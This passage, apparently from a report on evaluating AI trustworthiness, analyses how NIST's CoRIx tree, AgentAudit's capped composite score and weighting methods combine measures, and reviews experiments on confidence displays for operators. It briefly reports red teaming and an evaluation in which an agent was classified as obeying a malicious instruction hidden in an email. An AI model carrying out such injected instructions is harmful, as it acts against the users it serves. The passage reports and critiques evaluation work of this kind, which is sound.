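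Suppose the data are 1, 3, 2 and 2, and the designers group the first two and the last two. With means, both groups score 2, and so does the root of the tree. With maximums, the groups score 3 and 2, and the root scores 3. The grouping also affects the result. If the 1 is in its own group and the other three numbers are in the second, the means are 1 and 2.33, and the root falls to 1.67. The 1 now has half the influence on the total, so the shape of the tree weights the data even if nobody chose the weights.

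Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same shape and the same summary rules can be partially ordered, provided each rule gives results that can be ordered. One tree ranks at or below another if its value is no higher at any node.

NIST's Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) is a measurement tree for how well an application keeps working across real situations and users. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST tried it out in a pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning trips. NIST used fixed prompts in model testing, red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them for ordinary purposes. Seven annotators labelled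 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications, each on one task. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher one means a greater risk that the application isn't valid and reliable. The last row of the table is a recalculation for comparison.

| | Travel planner | TV series | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
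| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Published total | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

The table shows how much each total depends on the rule at the root, but not whether the travel planner is better than the meal planner. NIST warns against comparing the columns because each is a different application doing a different task, and Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

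The published figures fit a rule that averages scores at the lower levels, except for the field testers' answers, where it takes the median. The root score is then the highest of the three test scores. In the meal planner's model testing, for example, the annotators' labels gave scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95 on five questions, with a mean of 6.30. In field testing, the annotators' mean of 3.56 and the field testers' median of 2.03 average 2.80. The meal planner's root score is 6.30, from model testing.

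For a risk score, the maximum is a cautious choice because a good result in one test can't offset a bad result in another. But it tends to overstate the risk, because it favors tests that erred on the high side. If three tests each estimated a true risk of 4, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 1, the highest result would average about 4.85. The meal planner's total comes from a test for which NIST lists only eight prompts. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the high scores came from small samples and fed directly into the total.

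Field users gave the same meal planner a risk score of only 2.03. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the application was asked, and only a small part from users being easier to please than experts. On the five questions from model testing, the annotators' scores average 2.84 for the field dialogues and 3.41 for the red-team dialogues, in which people were trying to cause failures.

Some of the fixed prompts read like mid-conversation replies, with openings such as "Actually, this is what I meant". Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not reflect how people plan meals. They also consider that users may have missed problems. The annotators' risk score of 5.12 for out-of-date information in the field dialogues gives that some support. A developer who saw only the 6.30 would have no reason to consider any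 of these explanations.

Using a median instead of a mean also affects the total. The field testers' scores for the TV application on five questions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would drop to 3.46, red teaming would have the highest score of the three tests, and the total would fall from 4.29 to 3.55.

The annotators' question about low-value information may reflect the annotation procedure more than the applications. All three applications scored 4.69 on it in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing, and applications with such different jobs would be unlikely to match so closely. The question still raises every application's overall field-testing score. Without it, the annotators' mean for the meal planner in field testing would be 2.92 instead of 3.56.

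Readers can find such problems because NIST published the branches. Mark Przybocki, head of the NIST division responsible, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient", and that evaluators can examine particular behaviours or use a high-level score. ARIA does not certify products. NIST plans to explore weights for individual items and ways to carry measurement uncertainty up the tree. In September 2026, it published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind. A tree lets readers inspect how the measures are merged, but it doesn't show that the designers' rules for merging them are justified, and a buyer who reads only the score at the root learns no more than an ordinary composite score would show.

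### A cap on the total

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) developed *AgentAudit* in an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The software reads the record of what an AI agent did and scores ten parts of its work from 0 to 100. It combines the ten scores into a weighted mean, the Composite Trust Score, and uses a cap to stop the average from hiding a severe failure.

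By default, 15% of the weight goes to whether the user's instruction stayed unaltered and 15% to whether the agent's tools returned correct results. Planning, choice of tools, use of tools and reasoning about safety get 10% each. Memory, security and faithfulness to the tools' results get 8% each. Execution integrity, which is how closely the agent kept to the expected course of action, gets 6%.

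With these weights, an agent that scored zero for security and 95 for everything else would get 87.4. Nag and colleagues therefore cap the total at 30 if the score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or less.

The cap makes the total jump when a critical score reaches 30. Suppose all ten parts have equal weights and nine of them score 95. If the tenth is one of the three critical parts and rises from 29.9 to 30, the total rises from 30 to 88.5. A tenth of a point then separates a failed agent from an apparently excellent one, although some part scores depend on a language model's judgment and can't be that precise. A ceiling that rose gradually with the critical score would avoid the jump.

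The cap also misses some serious failures. A score near zero for the user's instruction means that an attacker's instructions replaced it, but this part can't trigger the cap. An agent that scored 0 on this part and 95 on the others would get about 81 overall. Averaging can also hide failures within the security score, which is a weighted mean over six kinds of attack. An agent that scored 95 against three kinds and zero against the other three would get at least 42.75 for security, well above the level that triggers the cap.

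Nag and colleagues ran five models on nine tasks, once each. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1, GPT-5 80.6, Sarvam 105B 57.6, Llama 3.3 70B 45.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22.6. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, which Nag and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

The email task contained an attack hidden in a message. AgentAudit classified Claude Sonnet 5's run as "unsafe compliance", meaning that the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out, but gave the run a composite score of 91. GPT-5 scored 30, and according to AgentAudit it avoided the attack only because it didn't understand the task. Either the classification of Claude's run is wrong, or the composite score didn't reflect the kind of failure that the cap should catch. The classification may well be wrong, since AgentAudit also reported unsafe compliance by both models on a trip-planning task that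 contained no attack.

Nag and colleagues describe the weights as defaults that nobody has yet calibrated against data. They publish all ten part scores in each agent's report, so a buyer can ignore the total.

### Weights from the people who bear the risk

Confiance.ai, a research programme backed by the French government, derives its merging rule from stakeholders' preferences. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023), the programme's researchers accept that trustworthiness can't be measured in the strict sense used for physical quantities, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with. They argue that its attributes can still be placed on scales and combined.

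*AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, by Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, describes a four-step method for combining measures. Evaluators first arrange the attributes in a tree. The paper lists six broad attributes for it: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. Evaluators then choose a metric for each attribute at the bottom of the tree, convert every result to a common scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully satisfied), and combine the converted scores.

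The conversion already involves preferences. If a safety engineer regards 90% accuracy as worthless and 99% as fully satisfactory, then 95% accuracy scores 0.56 on a straight-line scale from 0 to 1. If a sales manager starts the scale at 50% instead, the same accuracy scores 0.92, so the two could agree on every weight and still get different totals.

Mattioli and colleagues recommend a technique called MACBETH for building these scales. A person compares two levels of performance at a time and describes the difference in words, from "very weak" to "extreme". Software then looks for numbers that fit all the answers and flags contradictions. Weights can come from similar questions, in which the person imagines a system that is poor on every attribute and judges how much it would help to improve one attribute at a time from poor to good.

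A weighted sum of the converted scores assumes that the attributes don't interact, but they often do. If testers measure accuracy and robustness on similar images, a sum partly counts the same strength twice. Other attributes are valuable mainly in combination, as when a drone needs both good detection and good security. Mattioli and colleagues propose the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every combination of attributes as well as to each one alone. For two attributes it is

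total = lower score + w × (higher score − lower score)

where w is the weight of the higher-scoring attribute on its own, and the two together have a weight of 1. Suppose a drone scores 0.9 for detection and 0.3 for security. If each attribute alone has a weight of 0.5, the total is 0.6, the ordinary mean. If the drone needs both and each alone has a weight of only 0.2, the total is 0.42. If the attributes overlap heavily and each alone has a weight of 0.8, it is 0.78. A weight of 0 gives the minimum and a weight of 1 gives the maximum, the rule at the top of NIST's tree.

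This flexibility requires many weights. With six attributes, 62 combinations each need a weight, not counting the empty set and the full set. Allowing only interactions between pairs reduces the free weights to 20. *Practical extension of MACBETH methodology to deal with sophisticated preferences' models* reports that most procedures for inferring such weights from people's preferences make this restriction. It also describes inference as better suited to complex, critical decisions than asking for the weights directly. Even 20 weights are a lot to infer from a few interviews, and an operator and a regulator may well give conflicting answers.

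In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the combining step as work in progress. A later paper from the programme, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), bases it on tropical algebra, which replaces addition with taking a maximum or minimum. Whatever the formula, a method based on preferences can at best reproduce what stakeholders want. Data on failures is needed to find out whether systems with higher totals fail less often.

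### Does the ranking survive other weights?

Since people can dispute any set of weights, evaluators should check whether reasonable changes would alter the ranking. For two systems and a weighted mean, this takes one line of arithmetic. Let P be the sum of the winner's leads on the parts where it does better, each multiplied by its weight, and let Q be the same sum for the loser. Suppose a critic may multiply or divide each weight by any factor up to k. The worst case for the winner shrinks its leads to P/k and enlarges the loser's to kQ, so the winner is certain to stay ahead if

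P/Q > k²

Rescaling the weights so that they again add up to 1 doesn't change who is ahead.

Drone A scores 21 points higher than drone B on each of three parts and 49 points lower on security, so A ranks above B under a plain mean. A's leads total 63 points, about 1.29 times its 49-point deficit. Multiplying the security weight by about 1.13 and dividing the other three weights by the same factor is enough to erase A's lead, so the ranking deserves little trust.

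The same check works on AgentAudit's results, with the nine tasks as parts of equal weight. Sarvam 105B leads Llama 3.3 70B by a total of 221 points on six tasks and trails by 114 on the other three, so changing the weights by a factor of about 1.4 can reverse their order. A bank might reasonably double the weight of the banking, email and jailbreak tasks (a jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules). Llama would then lead by 50.4 to 49.8.

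Claude Sonnet 5 leads GPT-5 by a total of 133 points across five tasks and trails by a total of 2 across two others, so its first place holds even if the task weights change by a factor of eight. But 127 of those 133 points come from the email and jailbreak tasks, on which GPT-5 hit the cap. On the other seven tasks, the models average 95.6 and 95.0. A ranking can therefore stay the same under almost any change of weights and still depend on two single runs and one judge. A partial ordering would not rank either model above the other, because GPT-5 is one point ahead on each of two tasks.

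When comparing more than two systems, evaluators can draw thousands of random sets of weights from a chosen range and count how often each system ranks first. They should agree on the range before seeing the results, preferably with operators and safety engineers as well as buyers. They can also resample the tasks and repeated runs, and try other scales and merging rules. If the top-ranked system keeps changing, evaluators should report a tie and show the separate scores.

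Drawing weights at random does not replace setting minimum requirements. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, drone A beats drone B in about two-thirds of the draws, even though A's security score is 25. Evaluators who consider that score unacceptable have to reject A before averaging the scores.

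## Do trust displays improve operators' reliance?

A score that ranks a radar aid's decisions well prevents errors only if operators who see it reject more of the wrong labels without also rejecting many of the right ones. Supporters of trust displays expect operators to do this once they can see how sure the system is. Critics reply that people follow such displays whether or not the information is good, and often have no better judgment of their own to use when the system is unsure.

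The experiments measure four outcomes, which many reports don't clearly separate. Felt trust is what people report in questionnaires, and a display can raise it without changing any decisions. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Joint performance is how often the person and the system together reach the right decision. The fourth outcome is the burden on the operator, in workload and response time.

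Designers have tried several forms of display. The simplest puts a number beside each decision, such as "92%". A trend graph shows how the system's confidence changes over time, and a gauge or colour gives a rough level at a glance. A trust map marks regions of strong and weak performance. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) uses a similar display for one region only, showing the AI's accuracy on people similar to the one in the current case. A robot can also report its predicted performance before it starts a task.

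### Warnings for pilots and drivers

Some of the best evidence for trust displays comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

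However, the aid's confidence was unusually informative. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later experiment, points out that the aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials but only 25% of low-confidence ones. If there were two possible responses, a pilot who always did the opposite of low-confidence advice would have been right on 75% of those trials. Some pilots reported a strategy like this, which meant rejecting low-confidence advice even when it was right. Engineers who knew these figures could have programmed the aid to reverse its low-confidence advice, without any display.

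Displays have also helped drivers take over from automated driving systems. In a 2013 study, Helldin and colleagues showed the car's uncertainty as seven bars in the instrument cluster. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than a control group and could spend longer on other tasks. In *Automation Transparency*, a driving-simulator study, uncertainty information made takeovers safer, but the visual display increased workload and interfered with other tasks.

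When the car's uncertainty rises, drivers can look at the road for evidence that doesn't come from the car's software. Many other operators have no such independent evidence to check.

### When person and system make the same mistakes

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied a case without that advantage. They recruited 72 people online to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, received information from an AI model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Some also saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

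Showing participants the model's confidence score changed their reliance as intended. When confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score chose the model's prediction more often than those who didn't. Below 80%, the score made little difference. Without the score, participants relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. The pattern held even when relying on the model meant handing over the decision without seeing its prediction.

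Joint accuracy did not improve. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Participants seldom disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, so they had little to gain by switching to its answer. The cases where its confidence was low were usually hard for people too.

How much a trust display helps depends on this overlap. Suppose an aid shows high confidence on 80 of 100 radar tracks and gets 76 of them right, and shows low confidence on the other 20 and gets 12 right, for a score of 88. An operator who uses the display as its designers intended leaves the 80 to the aid and decides the other 20 personally. If the operator also gets 12 of the 20 right, the team still scores 88. If the operator can call the aircraft by radio, and so gets 18 right, the team scores 94. The display is the same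 in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from the radio.

Doctors and AI can also struggle with the same cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of examiners looking for disease in the oesophagus, wrong AI guidance misled examiners mainly on cases where they had low confidence, and the AI's assessment was often unstable on those cases. A confidence display might have warned the examiners, but it would not have given them a better answer.

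Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, which were bar charts showing how much each fact about a person had contributed to the prediction. The charts had no visible effect on reliance or accuracy, but only nine people saw them, so this is weak evidence that explanations don't work. The result for confidence scores is firmer because it compares two groups of 36, but those groups are still too small to rule out a small gain in accuracy.

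### Robots that rate themselves

Several experiments with people have tested machine self-confidence, the score that a robot calculates by simulating its own plan. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 online participants to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, or abort the mission. Before some tasks, they saw a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

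Teams failed significantly less often with reports calculated from the simulations than with no report. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their printed test statistic and sample size imply about 0.15. People also aborted more missions when they had a report, which is often sensible when a mission is hopeless but doesn't achieve the mission's goal.

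The robot's reports hardly changed felt trust. The abstract mentions small increases, but neither trust score rose significantly. Good driving had a much larger effect, raising both scores by about one standard deviation, so people evidently learned more about the robot from watching it drive than from its reports.

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues subtracted the number of moves the participant made from the number the robot made and divided by the total, which gives 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the participant did. Participants took over more when the report was "bad" or "very bad". But some participants received randomly chosen reports, and they tended to follow them too. The significance tests for failures and felt trust left out the random reports, so the published results don't show how much of the benefit came from accurate information and how much from a general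 prompt to be careful. Israelsen and colleagues mention two later studies, one that compared calculated reports with random ones and one that used a physical robot, and describe the findings as similar.

### More caution without better judgment

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* measured all four outcomes in one experiment. For 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw each piece of advice labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they had learned meant 90% and 60% respectively.

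Every student also used two versions of the aid's display. The plainer one showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion and how it had adjusted for factors such as rain, so a careful student could spot a factor the aid had missed.

| | Label shown, compared with no label | "Somewhat" compared with "highly" confident | Fuller display compared with plainer |
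|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | No change | Less often | More often |
| Wrong advice rejected | No change | More often | No change |
| Telling right advice from wrong | No change | No change | Better |
| Time for correct decisions | No change | Longer | Shorter |
| Workload | No change | Higher | Lower |
| Felt trust | No change | Not measured | Higher |

The middle column shows that the students noticed the labels and acted on them. They became more suspicious of all the less confident advice, so they caught more errors but also rejected more good advice. This differs from the icing experiment because advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than its opposite. A student with no other evidence should have accepted it every time, and doing better required checking the details.

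The fuller display helped, mostly because students accepted more of the correct advice. They didn't reject more of the wrong advice, although the screen showed the evidence of each error. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. That trade is reasonable when errors do little harm, but it would be wrong for a Patriot crew, whose errors can kill people.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are similarly mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design, found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved users' performance, although one user wrote, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level". The effect of a performance display was close to significant.

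In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%, which supports the idea that people benefit most from information they can check. In contrast, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept them, without improving accuracy.

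Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone on a difficult task were right 37.0% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these questions, they would have scored much higher by accepting every answer, so their main problem was relying on the AI too little.

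*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither this confidence nor how much people said they relied on the AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly reject confident accusations from an AI.

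### Clinicians, cadets and controllers

Professionals might use displays better than students do, because they know more about the task. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 health professionals, most of them radiologists, on ultrasound images of breast tissue. The AI, which was 81% accurate, suggested one of three diagnoses for each image (healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant tumour). The clinicians first diagnosed images without help, then with only the AI's suggestion. Later rounds added probabilities and then outlines of the suspected tumour.

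Suggestions with a confidence below 90% lowered clinicians' trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on five-point scales, compared with suggestions that had no score. Clinicians also spent about 50% longer on them. High confidence "substantially increased trust", according to the abstract, but the increase was only 0.10 points and could easily be due to chance.

The abstract also reports that high confidence led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy, but this probably comes from a misprint. In the results table, accuracy drops by 1.5 percentage points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). For both p-values to be right, the high-confidence estimate would have to be more than 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one. The two estimates are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time, and they would be for accuracy too if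 the p-values were swapped. In that case, accuracy fell on low-confidence images, which were presumably harder, and high confidence did not detectably reduce accuracy.

Even then, the study can't show that the display caused the changes. Every clinician went through the rounds in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have contributed, and low-confidence images might have slowed clinicians down even with no score on the screen.

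In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they saw a display of the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These results could mean that the physicians worked more efficiently or that they became complacent and checked less. Counting how many bad outlines they accepted would help show which explanation is right.

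A test can also measure the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the right diagnostic category, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. Researchers who recorded only the diagnosis would have counted those cases as resistance to bad advice.

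In the recent experiment closest to the Patriot's problem, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. Some of the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, and some from one still undergoing testing.

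Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from the well-tested source (8.5% versus 4.6%). The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate, 14%, so the ratio is more dependable than the two percentages. Among 702 university-educated civilians of similar age, the source's description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

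The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the well-tested source was no more accurate than the other. The cadets followed a claim about testing that they couldn't check, and a false claim would presumably have worked just as well. They also switched less than the civilians overall, which may partly reflect skill, since they got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians got 52%.

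Experienced operators can learn when to rely on a tool without any trust display. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, describes controllers who worked safely with tools that weren't dependable in all circumstances. They knew where each tool tended to go wrong and how to work around it, partly from daily use and partly from colleagues on the same watch. This knowledge takes time to build, and a software update can immediately make some of it obsolete.

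### How a display can mislead

A number can look more exact than the evidence behind it. If developers estimated a success rate of 87% from 100 labelled cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 94%, so an operator who prefers a decision marked 87% to one marked 85% is responding to noise. Rounding to "9 times out of 10" or using categories partly avoids this problem. But users have to know what a category like "somewhat confident" means, and two nearly identical scores can look very different if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

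A poorly calibrated score does more harm on a screen than in a report, because people act on it. If an aid shows 95% confidence for a group of decisions but is right on 70% of them, operators who accept everything above 90% will accept six times as many errors as they expect. People correct for this when they can see results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that, in earlier experiments, observed accuracy affected acceptance more than stated confidence did. A missile crew that rarely fires, however, has few chances to observe accuracy.

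A flat map of flights distorts how different they are from one another. Four flight paths can all be equally different, like the corners of a triangular pyramid with equal edges, but no flat drawing can show this. The best one is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides, so two of the six pairs look less alike than the rest. With hundreds of flights that differ in many ways, some distances will be badly wrong, and a flight can appear deep inside a region of high trust although nothing in the training data resembles it. If the software fills the gaps between known flights with smooth colour, areas with no evidence also look like areas with good evidence.

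Using colour to show confidence can mislead operators because colours already have other meanings. Red commonly marks hostile forces on military displays, so an operator in a hurry could take a red aircraft for an enemy when the designer meant that the classification was doubtful. Green can suggest that a track is safe or friendly when it means only that the software is confident in its classification, which could be "missile". About one man in 12 also has trouble telling red from green. Shapes, line styles or plain words avoid these problems.

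Displays can influence people simply by being there. Razin and Alexander describe research in which users relied on a general impression of whether to trust the system instead of examining each explanation critically, as many designers assume they do. They add that explanations can confuse people even when the system is trustworthy. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, found that some transparency seemed to improve operators' performance but that too much could reduce it. More information doesn't necessarily increase mental workload, however. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which tested displays for ships that avoid collisions automatically, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

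Visible safeguards don't always raise trust in the machine that provides them. In a simulation reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants saw a human academic adviser prepare a course schedule. When an AI corrected the adviser's mistake, participants trusted the adviser less but did not trust the AI more. In their medical version with 166 participants, automatic AI monitoring made people rate the human technician as more expert. Designers can't safely assume whether a cue will raise or lower trust, or whether it will affect trust in the AI or in the person working with it.

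### Testing the trust map on operators

Baugh and colleagues published the I/ITSEC trust map without testing it on operators. Zhang and colleagues had suggested research on displays like this, which describe a model's weak regions directly so that people don't have to infer them from a series of confidence scores. The idea is reasonable, but it needs an experiment to test whether it improves operators' reliance.

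In an experiment, qualified operators could use the network's advice to classify new flights as normal or abnormal. They would need evidence that the network lacks, such as filed flight plans or weather reports, because otherwise even a perfect display might not improve their decisions. Each operator would use two of five displays, in random order and on different flights.

| Display | What it helps to show |
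|---|---|
| Advice alone | Whether any display helps |
| Advice with the network's plain confidence | Whether the Trust value beats a score that costs almost nothing |
| Advice with the Trust value as a number | Whether the map adds anything to the number |
| Advice with the trust map | The effect of the full display |
| The same map with Trust values shuffled among flights | Whether operators respond to the information or just to having a map |

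The shuffled map matters most for detecting persuasion. If it raises felt trust as much as the real map does, the increase doesn't depend on the map's accuracy. If operators also make equally good decisions with both maps, the Trust values aren't helping them.

For each display, researchers would record how often operators follow wrong advice and reject right advice, how many final decisions are correct, how long decisions take, and how operators rate their workload and trust. In some sessions, operators would decide before seeing the advice, so that researchers can tell when it changed their minds. In others, they would see everything at once under a time limit, as they would at work. Some flights should be ones that the network gets wrong despite a high Trust value, because a display that works only when its scores are right could be dangerous.

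About 20 operators could be enough to test whether the map reduces reliance on wrong advice. They would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from following 50% of wrong advice with plain confidence to 40% with the map, if each operator sees 20 pieces of wrong advice with each display and all respond to the map in much the same way. If each operator instead used only one display, and operators varied by 15 percentage points in how readily they follow wrong advice, the same chance of detection would require about 55 operators per display.

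To collect 20 errors in 100 flights, researchers would have to make errors more common than they are likely to be in service. That could make every display look more effective than it is, because people watch an unreliable aid more closely. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people followed more wrong advice from automation whose accuracy was constant than from automation whose accuracy varied. A second phase should therefore use a realistic error rate over several weeks, even though each operator would then see few errors.

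The map may also be more useful before a shift than during one. A crew with a minute to decide has little time to find a flight among hundreds of coloured points. In training, the crew could spend an hour learning where the network tends to fail, as the air traffic controllers learned about their tools. To test this, researchers could have one group study the real map and another the shuffled map, then take both maps away and compare how many wrong classifications each group catches.

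## What to test before a metric is used

Validation has to start from the decision that someone will make with the metric. Suppose an experiment shows that operators follow wrong advice less often when they have the trust map. That is a good reason to put the map on their screens, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two networks, because every operator in the experiment worked with the same network.

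| Decision | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which system to buy | Systems with higher scores make fewer errors | Scores and error rates of several systems on the same job |
| Whether to release a system | Systems above the pass mark fail rarely enough | Failure rates in the intended operating conditions |
| Which outputs a person checks | Within one system, outputs with low scores are wrong more often | Labelled outputs from that system |

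A score can be good for one of these decisions and bad for another. Say network X has an average Trust value of 0.9 and gets 8% of flights wrong, while network Y averages 0.8 and gets 2% wrong. If each network's errors are mostly among its lowest-scored flights, the score is good for choosing which flights a person should check. But a buyer who picked the network with the higher average would get four times as many errors as with Y.

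### Validation as an argument

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) summarizes the psychologist Samuel Messick's 1989 view of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores. Messick argued that validity isn't a property of the test itself. In 2013 the measurement theorist Michael Kane described getting from a performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each needing its own evidence.

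Using a score to pick flights for review might depend on a chain of four claims. The first is that the software calculates the score correctly. The second is that another run, or another sample of flights, would give similar results. The third is that flights with low scores in testing resemble the flights that the network will get wrong in service. The fourth is that a person who reviews those flights makes better decisions than the network did. If the reviewers know no more than the network, the fourth claim fails, however repeatable the score is.

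*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, points out that more general conclusions need more evidence. It takes much less work to show that a score ranks errors on flights between Atlanta and Orlando than to show that it measures trustworthiness. A developer who needs only the narrower claim should make only that one.

Evidence that a metric is valid for one use doesn't validate it for another, even when the number is the same. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) separates the possible uses of its results for this reason, and adds that a reader who brings in new costs, base rates or rules for combining results has created a new use. A buyer who applies a different cut-off to a vendor's well-validated score has also created a new use.

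### What the score measures and what the tests cover

Many developers do not define what their metrics measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

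The definition of "abnormal" affects the results. A flight that detours around a storm is abnormal if the word means an unusual route, but normal if it means a possible threat, in which case a network that flags the flight has made an error. The testers have to choose a definition before anyone labels a flight, or they will be measuring two things at once.

Next, evaluators compare the test cases with the conditions in which the system will work. A large number of cases doesn't guarantee good coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight.

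Testers can also miss conditions that nobody has thought of. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team preparing to test an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, the team used STPA, a method for identifying when each command that a person or computer might give would be dangerous. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

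### Runs, judges and tasks

Testers can check whether the flight score is repeatable by processing the same flights twice, retraining the network from a different random starting point, and comparing results from two halves of the test set. If retraining changes the ranking of flights, the score is specific to one trained copy of the network, and evidence about that copy won't apply to the next.

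When people or language models do the marking, testers also need to know whether the judges agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading. Suppose two judges each call 95% of an agent's runs safe, but pick them at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much judges agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It works with more than two judges, missing ratings and ordered scales. Caban found no correction for chance agreement in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (47%). The sample was chosen partly to illustrate different failings, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole field. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about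 deployment. The first figure comes from Krippendorff's guidance, and the other two are Caban's judgment.

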